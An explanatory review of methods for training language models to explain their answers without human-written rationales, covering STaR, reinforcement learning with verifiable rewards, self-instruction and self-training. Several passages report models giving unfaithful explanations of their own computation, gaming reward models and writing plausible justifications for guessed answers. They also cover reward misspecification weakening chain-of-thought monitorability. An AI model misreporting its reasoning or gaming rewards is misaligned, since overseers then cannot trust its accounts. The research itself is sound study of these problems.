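# Training language models to explain their answers without human-written rationales

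## What does it mean for a model to explain its answer, and why train without human-written rationales?

A language model is a computer program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. It can answer a question and also write a few sentences that give a reason for the answer. Researchers call those sentences a rationale or an explanation, and they use the term self-rationalization when a single model produces both the answer and the rationale. Explanations are of practical interest to people such as fact-checkers, who want to know how a model reached its verdict before deciding whether to rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies this case at length.

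Researchers first taught models to explain their answers by paying people to write rationales and training the models to imitate them. Much of the later work avoids human-written rationales, partly because they are expensive and uneven in quality. A more basic problem is that a person's reason for choosing an answer may differ from the model's.

### Rationale first or answer first

An early dataset includes the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The right answer is "have fun", and a human annotator gave the rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." A model can write either the answer or the rationale first.

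In the answer-first order, the model draws the answer y from p(y | x), the probabilities of the possible answers given the question x, and then draws the rationale z from p(z | x, y). The rationale cannot influence the answer because it is generated afterwards. In the rationale-first order, the model draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z), so the rationale is part of the model's input when it answers. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) calls the rationale-first order "reasoning" and the answer-first order "rationalization".

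Whether a model writes its reasoning before or after its answer affects its accuracy. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples into a model's prompt, each with written steps before the answer. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried on a set of school mathematics problems. When they moved the steps after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no steps. The steps therefore helped because the answer could build on them, not merely because they brought out relevant knowledge.

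The measured benefit of reasoning before answering depends on the comparison. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared reasoning first with two kinds of direct answer in 36 models. For the first kind, they only asked for a bare answer, so the model could still write out its reasoning. For the second, they began the answer themselves and cut it off after a few words. The most accurate model gained 2.7 points from reasoning first over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones. Nothing prevented the model from reasoning in 16 of 20 published comparisons, so older figures may well understate the effect for models that reason unprompted.

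Still, writing the rationale first allows it to influence the answer but doesn't guarantee that it does. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that the model's internal computation may determine the answer before the model writes the first word of the rationale.

### Plausible, consistent, faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out two definitions that researchers still use. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. A third property, answer consistency, is how well the explanation supports the answer it accompanies (some measures use the correct answer instead). For example, the hamburger rationale supports the answer "have fun", but if the answer were "indigestion", the same rationale would sound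 just as sensible without supporting it.

An explanation can be plausible and consistent and still be false. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers at the AI company Anthropic found when they looked inside their model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path in the computation estimated the sum while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible, and the method does give 95, but it doesn't describe the computation the researchers observed.

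Whether this matters depends on the use. For someone who wants to learn addition, the school method is the better explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing rationale, and takes the rationale for the model's real grounds. They also warn against treating an explanation's usefulness as evidence that it reflects how the model works. If a system highlighted random content words when its answer was right and random punctuation marks when it was wrong, its users would make better decisions, because the nicer-looking highlights would go with the correct answers. But the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system works.

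Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any short explanation of a large computation leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring how faithful explanations are instead of seeking strictly faithful ones. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), researchers have put too much weight on plausibility, both when training language models and when evaluating their explanations.

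### Two ways of training, and a brake

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it more likely to produce a set of example outputs. To train a model to explain its answers this way, a person or a model must first write example rationales.

Reinforcement learning requires only a score for each output, called the reward. The model generates several outputs for the same question, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In a well-known case, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek drew 16 outputs per question and gave each one an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.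 Each correct output then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct outputs more likely, including their rationales, and the wrong ones less likely.

Pressure of this kind can pull a model away from ordinary language, or towards outputs that raise the score without the quality that the score was meant to measure, which is known as reward gaming. Many training methods therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, often a copy of the model from before the training began:

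training goal = average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when both models give every text the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek's penalty was light because β was 0.001 and every 400 steps the company replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training.

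### What human rationales offered

Two collections of human rationales shaped the early work. The e-SNLI dataset, from 2018, has about 569,000 items for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one item, a white race dog runs on a track in the first sentence and around his yard in the second. The label is "contradiction" and the rationale is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." The hamburger question comes from CoS-E, which Rajani and colleagues published in 2019. Paid online workers saw each question with its correct answer and wrote why that answer was the most appropriate.

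*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human-written rationales and finds three uses for them. Researchers gave the rationales to models as extra help with the task, trained models to write their own, and judged the models' rationales against the human ones.

Rationales did improve accuracy in some experiments. Rajani and colleagues trained one model to write CoS-E-style rationales before knowing the answer, then gave these to a second model that answered the questions. Accuracy on their development questions rose from 63.8% to 72.6%. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, got mixed results with a small model on the same dataset. It scored 69.5% without rationales and 87.8% with the human rationale in its input, but only 64.6% when it had to write a rationale along with its answer. The 87.8% overstates the benefit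 of rationales because the workers who wrote them had seen the correct answers and often gave them away, a fault known as label leakage. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, controlled for leakage and still found a benefit. Including rationales for only 5% of the training items improved performance by 47% on CoS-E and by 57% on ECQA, a more careful successor. In the same study, rationales from the language model T5 were a weaker training signal than human ones, but the T5 model used is small by later standards, so this is poor evidence against machine-written rationales in general.

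### Why researchers moved on

The first complaint about human-written rationales was that a good one takes far more work than a label. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) considered it infeasible to build a set of rationales by hand for every interesting problem.

Paying workers did not guarantee good rationales either. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that 529 different CoS-E items had the same rationale, "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys", probably all from one worker. Sun and colleagues sorted the 1,221 rationales in CoS-E's development set and found that 88% added no background knowledge. One rationale, for a question about why a person would like a large house, was "This word is most relevant". Stricter collection helps, and raters judged 86% of a sample of ECQA rationales to be informative. But some of the problems come from the task itself. Two people can give different and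 equally good reasons for the same answer, so a model's explanation may be good even if it matches neither. Workers also often have to justify a label that someone else assigned, and if they doubt it, they can offer only a hypothesis or a guess.

Training on human rationales has a more basic problem, which would remain even if the annotation were perfect. The model learns what a person would write, and nothing in the training compares this with the model's own computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that such explanations aim at plausibility and come with no guarantee of faithfulness. They add that people cannot supply labels for faithfulness, because anyone who understood how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Human rationales may not be accurate records of human thinking either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) repeats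 the view that people's explanations are stories made up afterwards to justify what they did.

Rewarding similarity to human text can favor explanations that contradict the model's own answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) consider a model that answers B when the correct answer is A. Its explanation will score higher for resemblance to the human rationale if it argues for A. Anthropic's researchers suggest that Claude's account of how it adds may also come from human text, because the model may have learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without them.

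DeepSeek argues that training on human-written rationales limits a model's ability, because a model that copies human reasoning picks up human biases and cannot discover better ways of reasoning that no person would have written down.

### How little annotation counts as none

Methods described as training "without human-written rationales" vary considerably in how much human help they use. In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues prompted a model with ten human-written example rationales and had it write rationales for the 9,741 training questions of a commonsense dataset. The ten examples set the style for the model's rationales.

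Another approach takes the rationales from a larger model. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) prompts a model with 20 billion parameters using seven handwritten examples per dataset, then gives its rationales as input to a model with fewer than one billion. Machine-written rationales that replace human ones in training are called silver rationales. The smaller model needs no annotators of its own, but it depends on what the larger one learned from people.

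DeepSeek went furthest with R1-Zero, which it trained without example rationales. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering and rewarded it only for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. However, its rationales were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, because the reward did not favour clear writing. DeepSeek did use example rationales for the finished model, R1, first collecting thousands with more conversational reasoning. Even R1-Zero began as a model that had already learned from a vast amount of text. If Anthropic's guess about arithmetic is right, a model can pick up human habits of explanation from that text before anyone trains it to explain.

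### What replaces the human example

Four sources of training signal can replace human rationales. The simplest is the correct answer. STaR keeps the rationales that lead to it as training data, while R1-Zero rewards them through reinforcement learning. This approach requires questions with known answers, and it also reinforces bad rationales that happen to reach the right answer.

A model can also generate its own training data, writing the rationales and sometimes the answers too, and then learn from a selection of them. The result depends heavily on that selection, because the model learns to imitate any faults that pass the filter.

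Automatic quality scores measure the explanation itself. In an early version, Hase and colleagues trained a model to write explanations that let a second model, the simulator, predict its answers. They penalized explanations that simply restated the answer, because restating is the easiest way to make an answer predictable. Any such score can be raised by some shortcut of this kind.

The last source is the model's behaviour when its input changes. If inserting one word into a question changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention that word, and a trainer can reward the model for mentioning it. Of the four signals, this one is most closely connected to what drove the answer. It is still indirect, because it is based on how the model behaves under certain changes, not on the computation behind that behaviour. Sun trained models to improve on several measures of faithfulness and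 found that improving one did not consistently improve the others.

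## How can a model learn to explain from correct answers alone?

The correct answer is the easiest of these training signals to obtain, because most question datasets already include it. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) used it in a simple training loop in 2022, and the reinforcement learning behind current reasoning models works on the same principle. Both rely on the assumption, which Zelikman and colleagues state openly, that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones.

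### The STaR loop

STaR starts with a pretrained model, a set of questions with answers, and about ten example rationales. Each round has six steps:

1. The trainer puts the examples in front of each question, and the model writes a rationale followed by an answer.
2. The trainer keeps the rationales that led to the correct answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the trainer marks the correct answer in the prompt and asks for a new rationale. This is hinted rationalization. If the model now gives the correct answer, the trainer keeps the new rationale too.
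4. The trainer deletes the hint, so the saved example looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.
5. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on everything kept. Starting from the original each time, and not from the previous round's model, helps to avoid overfitting.
6. The newly trained model goes back to step 1, and the loop continues until accuracy stops improving.

One of the hinted examples has the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The rationale is that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and that of the choices, a grocery cart makes the most sense.

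Without step 3, the model learns only from questions it can already answer, and it stops improving once it can't solve new ones. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the final model trained on rationales that reached the correct answer without a hint for 78.2% of the questions, and on hinted rationales for another 8.5%.

### Why STaR resembles reinforcement learning

STaR uses only supervised fine-tuning, but Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates a policy gradient, the standard way of training a model to earn more reward. The model first draws a rationale r and then an answer, so its probability of giving the answer y to the question x is a sum over all the rationales it could have written:

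p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

Let the reward be 1 if the model's answer ŷ matches the correct answer y, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on one question is then

J = Σ p(r, ŷ | x) × reward(ŷ)

where the sum covers every possible pair of rationale and answer. To raise J, the trainer needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The reward does not depend on the parameters, so only p changes. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, which turns the sum back into an average over the model's own samples:

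gradient of J = average of [ reward(ŷ) × gradient of log p(r, ŷ | x) ]

The second factor is the direction that makes the sampled rationale and answer more likely, and supervised fine-tuning on that sample follows the same direction. Multiplying by a reward of 1 leaves the direction unchanged, while multiplying by 0 removes the sample, as step 2 of the loop does.

The match is approximate. STaR takes the model's most probable token at each step instead of sampling at random, so its estimate is less noisy but it explores fewer rationales. It also takes many training steps on the same batch, although the formula holds only for samples from the current model. Hinted rationales depart further from the formula because they come from p(r | x, y), the model's distribution when it already has the answer, but STaR trains on them as if they came from p(r | x).

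### What the loop achieved in arithmetic

Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on adding two numbers of up to five digits with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The rationale was a scratchpad in which the model added one pair of digits per line and recorded the carry. At first the model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. One round of training with hints raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without scratchpads.

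With hints, the model learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas it otherwise generally had to become good at one length before it improved on the next. Hints made much less difference on school math word problems, where hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions and accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%.

The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. According to Zelikman and colleagues, the model's first-round accuracy has to be above chance. This is a low threshold for arithmetic, since a random number is almost never the right sum, but GPT-2, an older and smaller model, still could not get started.

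### Learning from wrong answers too

STaR discards its failed rationales, but a bad rationale is also useful for training when it can be compared with a good one. In *Improving Language Model Reasoning with Self-motivated Learning*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) used such comparisons with Llama 2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. For the question "Would a pear sink in water?", they gave the model the correct answer, "No", and asked for a rationale, then did the same with the wrong answer, "Yes". Both example rationales start from the premises that a pear is less dense than water and that less dense objects float, but the first concludes that the pear would float and the second that it would sink.

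They then showed the model the question and the rationale, without the supplied answer, and had it answer again. They labelled the rationale high-quality if the supplied answer and the new answer were both correct, and low-quality if both were wrong. If only one was correct, they discarded the rationale. Further filters required a high-quality rationale to contain the correct answer and no incorrect one. For multiple-choice questions, the rationale had to include the text of the chosen option. For numerical questions, two answers counted as equal if they differed by less than a millionth. These filters do not prevent label leakage, since a rationale that merely restates the correct answer can pass them all.

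The high-quality rationales served for supervised fine-tuning. Pairs of good and bad rationales for the same question then trained a reward model, which gives each output a score, with the ranking loss

loss = −log σ(score of good − score of bad), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the good rationale scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 when the bad one scores 2 points higher. Training therefore raises the good rationale's score relative to the bad one's. The last stage was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how far each update can move the model. A Kullback–Leibler penalty also discouraged drift from the fine-tuned model.

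Feng and colleagues compared three rewards for this stage:

- **Simple** gives a positive reward for a correct answer and a negative one for a wrong answer.
- **Model** uses the reward model's score.
- **Correction** gives a negative reward for a wrong answer. For a correct answer, it gives the simple reward or the reward model's score, whichever is higher.

The simple reward, which only checks the answer against the answer key, beat the reward model's scores (the model reward) on six of seven datasets. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy was 53.3% after fine-tuning alone, 68.3% with the model reward, 76.1% with the simple reward and 80.0% with the correction reward. Feng and colleagues attribute the model reward's weak result to reward gaming, since the reward model sometimes gave high scores to incorrect rationales. The correction reward did best overall, but a poor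 rationale that ends in the right answer still receives at least the simple reward, however low the reward model scores it.

### How many kept rationales are lucky guesses?

Filtering by answer works well when bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. This is true of addition problems, where a mistake in the scratchpad almost always produces a wrong sum. Filtering is less reliable for multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right answer.

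Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and writes a sound rationale for each of those. On the rest it guesses evenly among n options and writes a rationale to go with the guess. The filter keeps all the known answers and one in n of the guesses, so the share of guesses among the kept rationales is

((1 − k) / n) / (k + (1 − k) / n)

With k = 40% and two options, the filter keeps 40 known answers and 30 lucky guesses out of every 100 questions, and guesses make up 43% of the training data. With five options it keeps 12 lucky guesses, or 23%. The problem is worst where the model has most to learn:

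| Answers the model knows | Guesses among kept rationales, two options | Guesses among kept rationales, five options |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 64% |
| 40% | 43% | 23% |
| 80% | 11% | 5% |

Real models can beat random guessing without reasoning any better. Simple shortcuts, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, reach about 30% accuracy on CommonsenseQA. If a model knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest at that rate, 31% of its kept rationales would come from guesses. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions yield many poor rationales, and they leave open how to filter them out.

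Checking only the answer can let bad reasoning through. In one example from Zelikman and colleagues, the question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home. The model correctly chose "tree", but its reason was "Squirrels are not small dogs." Drawing more samples makes this problem worse, because a model that only guesses on a five-option question has a 97% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. When Zelikman and colleagues tried making sampling more random instead of using hints, correct answers with incorrect reasoning became more common, and the arithmetic scratchpads eventually turned into nonsense.

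Still, the filter raises the share of sound rationales. In the example with k = 40%, they make up 40% of what the model writes, but 57% of what the trainer keeps when questions have two answer options and 77% when they have five. Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 online workers to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the earlier one. This suggests that training made the rationales more plausible, though the comparison covered only 50 questions.

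Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give the assumption a mathematical form. They analyse the group-based advantages that DeepSeek used. Let s be the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, p the share of sound rationales, α the chance that a sound one leads to the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. In a large group, the average advantages are

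sound: (1 − p)(α − β) / s  unsound: −p(α − β) / s

Training favours sound reasoning on average as long as sound rationales reach the right answer more often than unsound ones (α > β). Suppose 40% of rationales are sound (p = 0.4), sound rationales always reach the right answer (α = 1), and unsound ones reach it half the time (β = 0.5). Right answers then get an advantage of about +0.65, whether or not the rationale is sound, and wrong answers get −1.53, so unsound rationales average −0.44. STaR lacks this penalty because it discards wrong samples.

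The proof does not cover two cases. First, if the model has no sound rationale for a question, p is 0 and training can only reinforce lucky guesses. It reinforces them more strongly when correct outputs are rare, since each gets an advantage of +2.1 when 3 of 16 are correct, but +0.6 when 12 are. Second, if the model can reach the answer without relying on its rationale, α and β are equal, both average advantages are zero, and the reward does not favour better reasoning.

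Experimental evidence that reasoning improves in practice is mixed. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training, counting an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and a judge model approved the reasoning. The trained model did better however many attempts they allowed, up to 1,024. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also used a judge model and found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of three models' correct outputs. When they trained one of these models further on mathematics problems, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct outputs with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. The exact share is uncertain because judge models can be too strict about minor issues such as unsimplified fractions.

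These two results are compatible. If accuracy doubled from 40% to 80% and 30% of correct answers still had flawed reasoning, correct answers with sound reasoning would rise from 28% to 56% of all outputs, and those with flawed reasoning would rise from 12% to 24%. Readers would see more good explanations, but a correct answer would be no better a sign of sound reasoning than before.

Ding and colleagues also found that flawed reasoning can be useful early in training. When they treated correct answers with flawed reasoning as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but reached higher accuracy on competition problems. Their final method gives +1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. A reward of 0 is above average while most answers are wrong, so training first encourages correct answers with flawed reasoning,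 then discourages them once correct answers outnumber wrong ones and the average rises above 0.

### What hints teach

Hinted rationalization gives the model the answer so that it doesn't have to guess. The model then only needs to write something that ends with that answer, without considering and perhaps rejecting other possibilities, as it would have to if it were finding the answer itself. *STaR*'s appendix has an example from a run in which the training data included hints. The question was where Billy might have been waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport but concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station", which was the hinted answer.

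*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) measured this tendency in a small test by giving a model a wrong answer in place of the correct one. On 44 multiple-choice science questions, the model reached that answer 59.1% of the time. In a STaR loop the supplied answer is always correct, so the filter cannot separate a rationale that derives the answer from one that only justifies it.

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated how showing a model the answer before it writes a rationale affects training on that rationale. They had the model Qwen3-8B write rationales for 935 mathematics problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request to reach it. They kept only rationales that reached the correct answer and trained a copy of the model on each set. On a standard mathematics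 test, the copy trained on rationales written without the answer scored 95.1%, about the same as the original model, while the other copy scored 78.9%. The rationales written with the answer were shorter, but training on the others cut to the same length still gave a score of 95.0%, which rules out length as the cause.

Most of the drop in score came from rationales that gave the answer early. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the text in 47.4% of hinted rationales and 26.6% of unhinted ones. When Lee and colleagues trained only on the early-answer rationales, the score was 64.2%. After they deleted only the line that first gave the answer, it recovered to 88.8%. The wording of the request mattered more than the presence of the answer. Asking the model to derive the answer before stating it reduced the drop from 16.2 points to 4.3, and two more neutral instructions reduced it to about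 one point.

The habit carried over to new problems without hints, where the copy trained on hinted rationales stated its answer early more often. Part of this difference comes from its longer outputs. On problems that all the models solved, the gap was 9.4 percentage points when Lee and colleagues measured the answer's position as a share of the text, but only 2 to 4 points when they counted characters.

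Using hints only for failed questions, as STaR does, still lowered the score by 4.0 points. Hints helped in STaR's own experiments, but those started from a much weaker model. GPT-J could barely add, so a hinted scratchpad taught it a procedure it lacked, while Qwen3-8B already had a good procedure that it could lose. The type of question matters too. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, and hints raised STaR's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which is also multiple-choice.

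In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) found a different drawback when they trained a model to explain which of two responses was better. After training on hinted rationales, the model did well on comparisons like those in the training data, but on a different benchmark it did worse than before training. They suspect that the hinted rationales were too unlike what the model would write by itself. Filtering without hints barely changed accuracy, which might be expected because many correct judgements are lucky guesses when there are only two options. The model did best on the different benchmark when trained on pairs of rationales, one leading to the right judgement and one to the wrong one.

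In on-policy self-distillation, a more recent method, the model writes its own attempt without the answer. A copy of the model, given the reference solution as a hint, then supplies a target for each next token. These targets can still carry over the solution's wording and order of steps. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) examines this method and proposes giving the copy an outline of the problem's structure instead of the full solution.

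### The same signal at scale

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the standard way to produce strong step-by-step reasoning. "Verifiable" means that a program can check the result, so the method suits mathematics and coding better than tasks such as essay writing. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a rule compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and tests check whether a program works. R1-Zero's reward adds an equally weighted score for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score the reasoning because it had seen models exploit such scores in large training runs.

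This reward led R1-Zero to write much longer rationales, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. The reward placed no requirement on the content of the text between the markers, or even on its language. For R1, DeepSeek added a separate reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which made the rationales easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

The reward also doesn't penalize errors that leave the answer intact. *ContextRL* (2026) gives the example of a physics question with pictures of magnets, where the model chose the correct option despite describing two south poles facing each other as attracting. A check of the final answer would give this output full reward. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) points out that a model could earn the full reward by guessing or recalling the answer and then writing a plausible justification. Zelikman and colleagues had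 raised the same possibility for STaR, and noted that such a model could choose answers in a biased way while giving unbiased reasons. It could also leave out a hint that had influenced its answer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how much a model's answers depend on its rationales. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding it for correct answers. To measure dependence, they cut each rationale off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its final answer changed. If cutting the rationale makes no difference, the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing the rationale. Dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and it ended close to zero on 18. They also had a second model infer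 the answer from the rationale, with and without the question. Agreement between the two inferences is a sign that the rationale was sufficient by itself, and it fell on 17 tasks.

Where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without a rationale worked about as well. In this case, α and β are nearly equal, and training does not constrain what the rationale says. On one matrix task, accuracy improved while the rationales shrank to vague plans. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues used small models and mostly puzzle-like tasks, so their counts may not hold for the largest reasoning models.

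*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is more hopeful, treating reasoning that an overseer can monitor as a possible by-product of ordinary training on correct answers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) regards this as luck that further training could undo. One danger it lists is that the model uses the same parameters to write the rationale and the graded answer, so rewarding the answer can change how the model writes its rationale, even if the reward ignores the rationale.

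## How can a model generate its own explanation training data from few or no labels?

STaR and its successors need a correct answer for every training question, and most text comes without one. A model can instead write its own training data, sometimes including the questions, and an automatic filter selects which examples to keep. Without correct answers to check against, the filter uses other signs of quality, such as the model's confidence, agreement between several of its answers, or a second model's rating of the rationale.

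### Writing new tasks from a few examples

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, taught GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to follow written instructions using mostly its own output. They began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote, each with an instruction and one example. The procedure then has five steps:

1. The trainer shows GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and has it write new ones.
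2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. GPT-3 writes examples for each instruction. It normally writes an input and then a response. For classification tasks it starts from the label and writes an input to match, because its inputs otherwise lean towards one label. For a grammar-checking task, for instance, it usually wrote grammatical sentences.
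4. A filter removes any instruction whose wording overlaps too much with one already in the pool. It also removes duplicates, identical inputs with different outputs, and responses that repeat the input.
5. The remaining tasks join the pool, and the loop repeats. At the end, the trainer fine-tunes the original GPT-3 on everything in it.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. On 119 tasks that GPT-3 had not trained on, GPT-3's score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Part of the gain probably came from learning how to respond to an instruction, since the original GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should have.

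The filter doesn't check whether a response is correct. When one of the researchers reviewed 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct. Wang and colleagues argue that faulty examples can still be useful because most have the right format or are partly right.

That argument is weaker when each response must also contain a reason, because a model trained on false but well-formatted reasons learns to write fluent, wrong explanations. The filter must also check both that the answer fits the question and that the reason supports the answer.

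*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) adapts self-instruction to questions that need reasoning. A model reads two example questions, writes a new one and solves it step by step. It then answers the new question several more times without seeing that solution, and a filter drops the question if the most common answer differs from the original one. A four-billion-parameter model trained on these questions did better on mathematics and science tests than one trained on the human-curated set that supplied the examples. Like STaR's filter, this one compares only final answers and can miss faulty steps. Those steps matter less here because the model is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for matching the final answer, and doesn't learn to imitate the written solutions.

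### Teachers and students

When only a few questions have labels, a model can label the rest itself. In self-training, a "teacher" model learns from a few labelled examples and labels a large amount of unlabelled text. A "student" model learns from those labels and becomes the next teacher.

Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021), in *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, extended this to reasons. They used BERT, a small model that classifies text and does not write it, so its reasons were highlighted words in the input instead of free text. People had labelled and highlighted 100 examples per class. Each round has three steps:

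1. The teacher learns to predict both the label and the highlights from the human-annotated examples.
2. The teacher annotates the unlabelled text, and the student learns to reproduce the result. Annotations count for more when the teacher is more confident in them.
3. The trainer copies the student's parameters into the teacher, which goes back to the human-annotated examples before the next round.

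Few highlights come from people, so the student's training goal also describes what good highlights should be like. It adds three penalties:

sufficiency = −log p(teacher's label | highlighted words only)

completeness = −H(label | all the other words)

coherence = number of highlighted words + number of switches between highlighted and plain text

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all labels are equally likely. Together, the penalties favour highlights that are enough to predict the label, leave nothing useful outside them, and form short unbroken phrases. Four highlighted words in a row in the middle of a text receive a coherence penalty of 4 + 2 = 6, while four scattered words receive 4 + 8 = 12. The penalties need to be used together because, with sufficiency alone, the model highlighted the entire input, which is always enough to predict the label.

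With self-training, the model's average F1 score for predicting labels across five datasets was 66. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. The same model scored 62 without self-training and 79 with full human annotation. Agreement with human highlights improved on four datasets but fell from 30 to 19 on the fifth, a set of medical articles.

After about ten rounds, the highlights drifted on most datasets as errors in the teacher's annotations accumulated. Label predictions settled only after 12 to 15 rounds, so someone tracking only accuracy could miss that the explanations had gotten worse. Bhat and colleagues recommend stopping early, based on a check against held-out human highlights, but this check requires more of the annotation that self-training is meant to reduce.

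### Two teachers for free-text rationales

In *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023) applied self-training to written rationales. They used T5 and 100 human-annotated examples per class from each of the e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE datasets. In ComVE, the task is to pick the more nonsensical of two sentences. They suspected that a model with so few examples would struggle to learn answers and rationales together, so they separated the two tasks.

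One method trains two teacher models. The predictor learns to answer a question, and the rationalizer learns to write a rationale from the question and its answer. Each teacher goes through its own rounds of self-training, and the rationalizer takes the predictor's answers as input. The two teachers then annotate all the unlabelled questions, and a single student model trains on these annotations to write an answer followed by a rationale.

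A rationalizer can ignore the answer and write something that suits the question in general. To discourage this, Veerubhotla and colleagues hide the answer and reward the rationalizer for being uncertain about what to write:

loss = −log p(z | x, y) − λ × H(z | x, answer hidden), with λ = 0.0001

They measured the result in several ways. One was word overlap with human rationales (BLEU). Another was the share of questions for which the model wrote a different explanation for every possible label when they swapped the labels in. They also measured how many more of the model's answers a simulator could guess after seeing the explanations, in percentage points. The averages over the three datasets were:

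| Training | Accuracy | Overlap with human rationales | Different explanation for every label | Simulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples only | 63.5% | 15.6 | not reported | 6.6 |
| Self-training, one model for both jobs | 68.1% | 15.1 | 72.6% | 5.6 |
| Dual teachers | 69.3% | 20.7 | 88.7% | 7.9 |
| Full human annotation | 76.8% | 21.5 | not reported | 13.8 |

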